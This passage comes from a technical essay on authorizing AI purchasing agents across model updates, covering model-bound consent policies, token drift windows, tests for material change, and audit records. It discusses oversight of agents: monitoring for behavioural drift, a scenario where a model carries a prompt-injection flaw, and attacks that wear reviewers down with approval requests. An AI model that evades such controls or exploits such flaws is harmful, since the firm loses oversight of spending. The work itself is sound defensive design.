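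The Panel also thought it safest for customers to give consent directly to the bank that holds their data. The UK instead left the regular requests for consent to the app's provider, which loses any customer who refuses. An agent vendor would have the same conflict of interest, so a request from the authorization server would be more trustworthy than one on the vendor's page. But a supplier's authorization server has no record of the agent's purchases elsewhere, so it would have to rely on the vendor for the comparison that makes the request worth reading.

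A rare request can be worthwhile even if the manager catches few bad updates. In the earlier example, where stopping the agent for renewal cost $500, the review had to catch a bad model more than 21% of the time. If the agent keeps working on Atlas 7.3 while the manager decides, the only cost may be $50 of her time. Against the same expected loss of $2,400, the threshold falls to:

$50 / $2,400 ≈ 2%

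Most of the cost in that example therefore comes from stopping the agent. But if ten services each took $50 of her time, the total would again be $500, and she would be less likely to read any of the requests carefully.

Larger organisations can let an administrator decide for many users. In a company of 500 employees, each with an agent that uses ten services, six model updates a year would produce 30,000 consent requests. At one minute each, these would take 500 hours, or more than 60 working days. An administrator could spend two days testing each update, 12 days in all, and would probably learn far more than the employees would. But one mistaken approval would affect all 500 agents, including those of employees who would have refused.

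Liu and colleagues provide for this with tokens that let an administrator bind an agent to a policy without asking each user. They consider these tokens suitable for automation inside a company, but they require the user's consent at the time of the request for highly sensitive operations and for access to another organisation's systems. Buying from an outside supplier counts as such access, and in the small firm the purchasing manager may be the only person who could act as administrator anyway.

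They also recommend that organisations set a maximum age for the record of a user's consent, after which the service might refuse the request or ask the user again. This would catch forgotten agents, as the Panel wanted. But if each service applied a 90-day limit separately, the manager would get 40 consent requests a year for her ten services even if the model never changed.

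## Deciding which updates need new authority

The firm can approve the buying agent once and still limit what a new model may do. In a combined design, the 90-day grant names `buying-agent`, as in relationship binding, and an attached policy lists which models may use which parts of the grant. The authorization server checks this policy each time it issues a token, so the agent keeps its approval after an upgrade but may lose some permissions.

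Existing drafts allow for this. Under the IETF (2026) draft on client instance assertions, which underlies the Agent Instance Profile, a user's consent covers the client and all its instances. The authorization server can also apply its own rules to each instance when it issues a token, and reject requests that break them. Since the instance's signed statement can name its model, those rules could cover the model too.

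The process would be:

1. The purchasing manager approves the grant and its model policy on one page, and the authorization server stores both.
2. Whenever the platform requests or refreshes a token, it submits a fresh signed statement that names the current model.
3. The server compares the model with the policy and includes only the permitted actions in the token.
4. The supplier's service checks the token as usual. It does not need to understand the policy, because a lower limit arrives as an ordinary scope such as `orders.create.max500`.

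If the policy does not cover the new model for some action, the agent keeps its other permissions while the manager decides. Kasselman and colleagues let the server refuse a request for that action or obtain further authorization from the user, for example through a push notification to her phone. Only the client can start the exchange in the OpenID protocol they suggest for this, so the server would have to refuse the larger permission first and leave the platform to request it.

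### A sample policy

The strictness of each rule should depend on how much the agent could cost the firm before somebody stops it:

possible loss = largest order × orders a day × days until somebody checks

With $5,000 orders, two orders a day and a weekly check, this is $70,000. A monthly budget of $30,000 would reduce it to $30,000. The firm might then choose its rules as follows (the amounts are only illustrative):

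| Possible loss | Model rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | Any version | Requesting quotes |
| Up to $3,000 | Minimum version | Orders up to $500 |
| Up to $30,000 | Approved list | Orders up to $5,000 |
| More than $30,000, or hard to reverse | Exact version and configuration | Signing a year's supply contract |

As a file, the policy might look like this:

```
{
  "principal": "firm-purchasing",
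  "agent": "buying-agent",
  "policy_version": 1,
  "expires": "day 90",
  "rules": [
    { "action": "quotes.negotiate",
      "model": "any" },
    { "action": "orders.create",
      "max_order": 500, "max_month": 3000,
      "model": { "id": "atlas", "minimum": [7, 3] } },
    { "action": "orders.create",
      "max_order": 5000, "max_month": 30000,
      "model": { "id": "atlas", "approved": ["7.3"] } },
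    { "action": "contracts.sign",
      "max_order": 60000,
      "fingerprint": "6c1f..." }
  ]
}
```

The monthly limit on small orders stops a model that may not place a $5,000 order from placing ten $500 orders instead. The minimum version is a pair of whole numbers, so software will not rank 10.0 below 7.3. It has no upper limit, so Atlas 12.0 would pass even if it had little in common with Atlas 7.3, which is why the sample uses a minimum version only for small orders. Correcting a typo would make the last rule fail, but that is tolerable for something the firm does once a year.

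Kasselman and colleagues want policies to be versioned and reviewable, though they do not propose a standard format for them. The `policy_version` field lets an investigator see which rules applied to a disputed order.

Somebody has to add up the orders across all 40 suppliers, which is easier if one authorization server checks the policy for them all. According to McGuinness, a server that follows the Profile can carry the agent's identity and model information into tokens for services in other domains. But the suppliers' own servers would have to trust that server, and each additional token in the chain could keep old information in use for longer.

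### When the parties disagree

The firm, the operator and the supplier may each want different models. A workable rule is that each can narrow the list and none can widen it for the others:

permitted models = firm's list ∩ operator's list ∩ supplier's list

Suppose the firm approves Atlas 7.3 and 8.0, the operator runs 8.0 and 8.1, and the supplier accepts 7.3 and 8.0. Only 8.0 is on all three lists. If the operator then retires 8.0, no model can place orders with that supplier until the firm and the supplier both add 8.1. In the meantime, the manager would have to place the orders herself.

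The firm's list sets the outer limit because the authority comes from the firm. Neither the firm nor the supplier can reasonably force the operator to run a model it considers unsafe, and the supplier has its own risks to manage. Kadaboina lets the relying service alone decide how strict to be. That makes sense for consent to the service's own terms, but a supplier paid for every box has little reason to object to a model that buys too many.

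Any of the three should be able to remove a model immediately, but only the firm should be able to add one to its own list. The authorization server would have to require the firm's sign-in for additions, because otherwise the operator could approve its own upgrade. If the operator also runs that server, the firm could sign the policy so that suppliers can detect unauthorized edits.

A small firm would probably accept whatever policy the operator suggested, and the operator has a reason to suggest "any version" throughout. The approval page should therefore describe the rule in plain language, such as "We may change the model for orders up to $500. For larger orders, we will ask you about each new model."

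A small firm is also unlikely to persuade an operator with thousands of customers to keep an old model running. The firm may have to either accept the new model or leave, but the policy at least ensures that it can decide before the new model places large orders.

### How long an old model claim can survive

The policy check is useful only if the server has up-to-date information. The drift window is the time during which a credential still describes a model that is no longer running. Its maximum length depends on three periods:

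- *T* is the lifetime of an access token.
- *E* is the lifetime of the attester's signed statement, or evidence.
- *R* is the remaining period in which the platform can refresh tokens from the server's stored information. For the firm on day 30, this is the 60 days left in its grant.

If the server requires newly signed evidence with every token request, a token can list the old model version for at most its lifetime, *T*. The delay is longest when the upgrade comes just after the server issues a token, because that token lists Atlas 7.3 until it expires.

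If the platform can reuse evidence until it expires, the operator might upgrade just after the attester has signed a statement. The platform could present that statement just before it expires, almost *E* later, and receive a token that lasts for another *T*. The maximum is then *E* + *T*.

If the server allows refreshes without evidence, it copies the old model name into each new token. The platform can keep refreshing until the end of *R*, and the last token lasts for another *T*, so tokens with the old name can remain valid for up to *R* + *T*.

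With *T* = 1 hour, *E* = 24 hours and *R* = 60 days:

| Rule for issuing tokens | Longest drift window | Result | Orders in that time, at two a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly signed evidence every time | *T* | 1 hour | Probably none |
| Evidence reusable until it expires | *E* + *T* | 25 hours | About 2 |
| Refresh from stored information | *R* + *T* | 60 days and 1 hour | About 120 |

The final hour in the last row is after the grant has ended, unless the server shortens the last token.

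These are upper limits. If the attester issues fresh evidence after a model change, as McGuinness requires, and the platform promptly presents it, the window is at most *T*. But the protocol gives the authorization server no way to detect a violation. The rule's literal wording even allows the third case, because the attester could sign a new statement and the platform could keep refreshing its tokens without presenting it.

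The length of *E* depends partly on how the platform sends the evidence. An example assertion in the IETF draft lasts five minutes, which would reduce the 25 hours to 65 minutes. The alternative, a client attestation, can last for hours or days in some systems, according to McGuinness. Platforms that use this method also prove with each request that they hold the agent's key. That proof shows that the software had the key recently, but the attester may have last confirmed the model days ago.

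McGuinness advises services that need current model information to use short-lived evidence and to require fresh evidence at each refresh. Authorization servers should keep access token lifetimes short relative to the time between the operator's model upgrades, and relying services should allow for those lifetimes in their own rules. Six upgrades a year means one about every 1,460 hours. A one-hour window after each upgrade is less than 0.1% of that interval, and a 25-hour window is about 1.7%. Both are small, but they come when the firm knows least about the new model.

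Carleton avoids the third case by forbidding refresh tokens. Under that proposal, when a platform retires an agent, the agent keeps access for at most *E* + *T*, the lifetime of its outstanding statement plus that of any access token.

None of the formulas includes the time before the attester learns of a change. If the operator uses an alias and takes three days to discover that the provider has moved it to a new model, the attester may have signed incorrect statements in good faith throughout that time. Those three days are in addition to the drift window.

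Very short-lived tokens also have drawbacks. An agent with five-minute tokens needs 288 a day instead of 24, and a ten-minute failure of the authorization server would stop it. The operator could instead keep one-hour tokens and send a security notice when it changes the model. The recipient could then discard its stored tokens and obtain new ones with updated limits, as Kasselman and colleagues suggest. This could shorten the window to seconds, but only if the operator sends the notice.

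### Who has to report a change

In the companion report to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) divide the work of keeping agents traceable among four parties:

| Party | Duties | In the firm's case |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Provide verifiable information about the model, and signal material changes that trigger re-attestation | Atlas's developer |
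| Agent developer | Build the systems that issue credentials and record who delegated what | Probably the operator |
| Deployer | Manage credentials, including re-attestation when the agent or its model changes | The operator |
| Cloud platform | Tie credentials to a trusted environment so that stolen ones do not work elsewhere | The operator's hosting company |

This is sensible to a point, since the developer is the first to know that a model has changed and the operator controls the agent's credentials. But the developer does not know the operator's instructions or what the agent buys, so it might consider an update minor even though the update makes the agent accept higher prices. The operator should therefore not assume that an update is harmless just because the developer sent no notice.

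This division does not specifically include the principal. The closest provision is a shared duty for agents that keep running after the user session in which they were authorised ends. Organisations need a clear policy on whether these agents' credentials expire, transfer or require new authorisation. The buying agent runs for almost 90 days after the manager's session ends, so the firm and the operator would have to write that policy themselves.

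Bengio and colleagues give fine-tuning and capability upgrades as examples of material changes, but they set no threshold for what counts as material, so an operator that must act on such changes still needs a test for recognising them.

### Four tests of material change

For the firm, a change is material if the manager would have refused it or lowered the agent's limits if she had understood its effects. Nobody can apply that definition directly, so the operator needs a substitute. Four candidates are any change to the configuration fingerprint, a new model version, wider permissions, and measured behaviour outside agreed limits.

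Suppose that the following happens in a year:

- The operator edits the prompt every week, and one of the 52 edits is material.
- It changes the model six times, and two of the changes are material.
- It adds two tools that need new permissions, and one is material.
- The provider makes one material change to a model without changing its name.

There are 61 changes, of which five are material. The tests would perform roughly as follows, with the behaviour row based on a trial described below:

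| Test | Alerts | False alarms | Material changes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any fingerprint change | 60 | 56 | 1 |
| New model version | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Wider permissions | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Behaviour outside agreed limits | About 6 | About 2 | About 1 |

The fingerprint misses only the provider's unannounced change, but 56 of its 60 alerts are false alarms. Besides wasting time, false alarms can wear reviewers down. Bengio and colleagues cite work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks that do this deliberately with approval requests.

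Kadaboina leaves open how detailed the fingerprint should be. Comparing the old and new configurations would at least show whether the model or the prompt had changed. But software that ignored small prompt edits would also ignore one that added a zero to a spending limit.

The version test is easy to apply, but it misses every material change made without a new version. The permission test produces the fewest alerts and is good at detecting a new kind of access, but it misses both material model changes because the new models use permissions the agent already has.

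A behaviour test looks for the effects of a change instead. The operator could give the updated agent 60 past purchasing decisions, without permission to place orders, and raise an alert if more than three of the resulting orders are bad. If each order is independent and the true rate of bad orders is *p*, the probability of an alert is:

1 − Σ C(60, *k*) *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(60 − *k*), for *k* = 0 to 3

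An agent that makes bad orders 2% of the time would trigger a false alarm in about 3% of trials. The trial would miss an update that raises the bad-order rate to 12% only about 6% of the time, but it would miss one that raises the rate to 5% about 65% of the time. Allowing only one bad order would cut that 65% to 19% but raise the false-alarm rate from 3% to 34%.

The table's figures are for a case in which four of the five material changes raise the rate of bad orders to 12% and one raises it to 5%. A trial follows every recorded change, so the weekly trials would include the provider's unannounced change. Somebody would have to assess 3,600 orders a year from 60 trials. Software could check prices and delivery dates, but a person might still have to judge whether the agent chose a sensible supplier.

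A purchasing trial would also miss most rare failures, as well as harm unrelated to purchasing, such as a new tool sending the firm's sales figures to an outsider.

Behaviour can also drift without any update. Bengio and colleagues describe Shanghai AI Lab research in which particular incidents stored in memory weakened the safety behaviour of agents that learn from experience. ACAP's fingerprint would not change in this case because it leaves out retrieved information. Bengio and colleagues therefore want continuous monitoring for drift that does not rely on the agent's own reports. The firm's authorization server or accounting software could do this simply by comparing spending with the previous month's each week.

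The tests work better together. A fingerprint change can trigger re-attestation and a trial without involving the manager. She would hear about an update only if the agent needed wider permissions or failed the trial. In the example year, she would get about seven requests instead of 60, and about one material change would still take effect without her review. For large orders, the firm could also require her approval of each new version, as the sample policy does, which would add a few requests.

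A new model that passes could still start with a lower limit. Bengio and colleagues favour relaxing approval requirements as an agent demonstrates reliability. But after 20 good orders in a row, the firm could be 95% confident only that the rate of bad orders is below about 14%, and success with $500 orders may not carry over to $5,000 ones. The limit should probably rise in stages.

### Grace periods for unfinished work

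An update may arrive in the middle of a task. Kadaboina's second open question is whether an agent whose consent lapses should be able to finish its current tasks while the service blocks new ones. The question is about changes to the service's terms, but it also applies to model changes. Letting an agent finish its tasks after a model change would violate the protocol's formally checked rule against calls after a fingerprint change, so Kadaboina would have to revise that rule and recheck the specification.

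"Current tasks" also needs a time limit, because a negotiation that began on day 29 could continue for weeks. The firm could give the agent 24 hours to complete existing deals on unchanged terms, without raising its price or approaching another supplier. At two orders a day, the firm would risk at most $10,000.

Where possible, a better solution is to let sessions that began on Atlas 7.3 finish on it while new sessions start on Atlas 8.0. The Profile suits this because each instance has its own signed statement, so both groups can have accurate tokens at the same time. This solution does not help if the operator is replacing Atlas 7.3 because of a security flaw, or if the developer has already withdrawn it.

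### Day 30 under three designs

Suppose that the operator requires fresh evidence for every token, and that tokens last an hour. Day 30 goes as follows:

- At 09:00, the agent, on Atlas 7.3, offers to buy 2,000 boxes from the supplier for $3,200. The offer is open until the end of the next day.
- At 10:00, the agent receives a new token.
- At 10:20, the operator moves the agent to Atlas 8.0.
- At 15:00, the agent tries to place a new order for $4,000.

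The firm's grant covers only Atlas 7.3 under exact binding, but covers `buying-agent` on any model under relationship binding. The combined design uses the sample policy.

| | Exact binding | Relationship binding | Combined design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pending $3,200 offer | Stays open, but the agent cannot confirm the deal | Stays open, and the agent can confirm or change it | Stays open, and the agent can confirm it unchanged during a grace period |
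| New $4,000 order | Blocked until the firm issues a new grant | Accepted | Blocked until the manager adds Atlas 8.0; orders up to $500 continue |
| Audit record | Shows a new grant for each model | Shows the same agent throughout, perhaps without a model | Shows one grant, with the model and policy version for each token |
| Emergency fix | Stops the agent until the firm approves it | Takes effect at once | Takes effect at once with lower limits |
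| Return to Atlas 7.3 | Possible if the old grant is still valid | Possible at any time | Possible if Atlas 7.3 is still on the list |

The pending offer is the least certain case. Atlas 7.3 had authority when it made the offer, and replacing the model does not withdraw it. If the supplier can accept simply by replying, the firm is probably committed under all three designs. But if the ordering service waits for the agent's final confirmation, exact binding would block that confirmation. The combined design would also block it unless there is a grace period, because $3,200 is above the new model's limit. The firm and the supplier should agree in advance whether an order needs the agent's final confirmation.

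Whether the supplier accepts the $4,000 order also depends on the drift window. If Atlas 8.0 had placed the order at 10:40, the token from 10:00 would still have listed Atlas 7.3, and the supplier would have accepted the order under all three designs. To prevent this, the operator would have to discard the old token when changing the model.

Under the combined design, the manager could look at the results of a trial that afternoon and add Atlas 8.0 to the approved list. The audit record might then contain:

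```
10:00  token issued     atlas-7.3  policy 1  orders to $5,000
10:20  model changed    atlas-8.0  reported by operator
11:00  token issued     atlas-8.0  policy 1  orders to $500
15:00  order refused    $4,000     above limit
16:10  policy changed   policy 2   manager added atlas-8.0
16:12  token issued     atlas-8.0  policy 2  orders to $5,000
16:13  order accepted   $4,000
```

Kasselman and colleagues want audit records to show which entity did what, under which authorization, and why its access changed. This record does, although the model names are only as reliable as the operator's evidence. With relationship binding alone, an investigator would see two ordinary orders from `buying-agent` and have to ask the operator which model drafted each.

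The combined design delayed the $4,000 order by just over an hour. If the manager had seen the trial results on day 28 and approved the model then, the order would not have been delayed. If she had been on holiday, the order might have waited a week, so the firm should name a second person who can approve models.

### Emergency fixes and returning to an old model

Suppose that on day 45, at two in the morning, Atlas's developer releases version 8.0.1 to fix a serious prompt-injection flaw in 8.0. The approved list includes only 7.3 and 8.0. The fixed version meets the minimum for small orders, but the agent would lose permission to place larger orders until the manager woke up and approved the update. That gives the operator a reason to leave the flawed version running overnight.

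The policy could include an exception for this:

```
"emergency": {
  "may_add": "operator",
  "same_model": true,
  "new_permissions": false,
  "max_order": 1000,
  "max_total": 5000,
  "hours": 72
}
```

This exception allows the operator to add a patched version of the same model for three days, with a limit of $1,000 an order and $5,000 in total. The server notifies the manager, and the exception expires unless she approves the version. An operator could call a routine upgrade an emergency, so the server should require a reference to the developer's security notice and limit how often the operator can use the exception.

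The operator or the supplier should also block version 8.0 so that nobody can return to it. Fresh evidence then becomes more important, because if the platform refreshes its token from stored information, the server will still have 8.0 on record and could refuse a token to an agent that already has the fix.

Suppose 8.0.1 chooses suppliers poorly, and on day 60 the operator wants to go back to Atlas 7.3. Under the combined design, 7.3 is still on the approved list, so the agent gets its full permissions back with the next token. Under exact binding, the result depends on whether the upgrade suspended the old grant or ended it. If the grant contains the condition "Atlas 7.3 only" and has not expired, it becomes usable again without anyone at the firm making a decision.

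Such an automatic return is convenient but not always safe. Atlas 7.3 may have the same prompt-injection flaw as 8.0. If so, it should be on the blocked list too, and the manager would have to choose between 8.0.1, which buys badly, and 7.3, which an attacker could mislead. She might keep 8.0.1 and lower its order limit until a better version arrives.

Restoring the old model also does not restore the agent as it was on day 29. The newer models may have spent 30 days adding notes about suppliers to the agent's memory, and Atlas 7.3 would now rely on those notes. Bengio and colleagues recommend saving checkpoints of an agent's memory so that the operator can restore an earlier one. If the firm did this, it would lose any useful notes from those 30 days and would still have to deal with the orders the newer models had placed. The manager could at least use the audit record to find those orders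 and cancel any that had not yet shipped.
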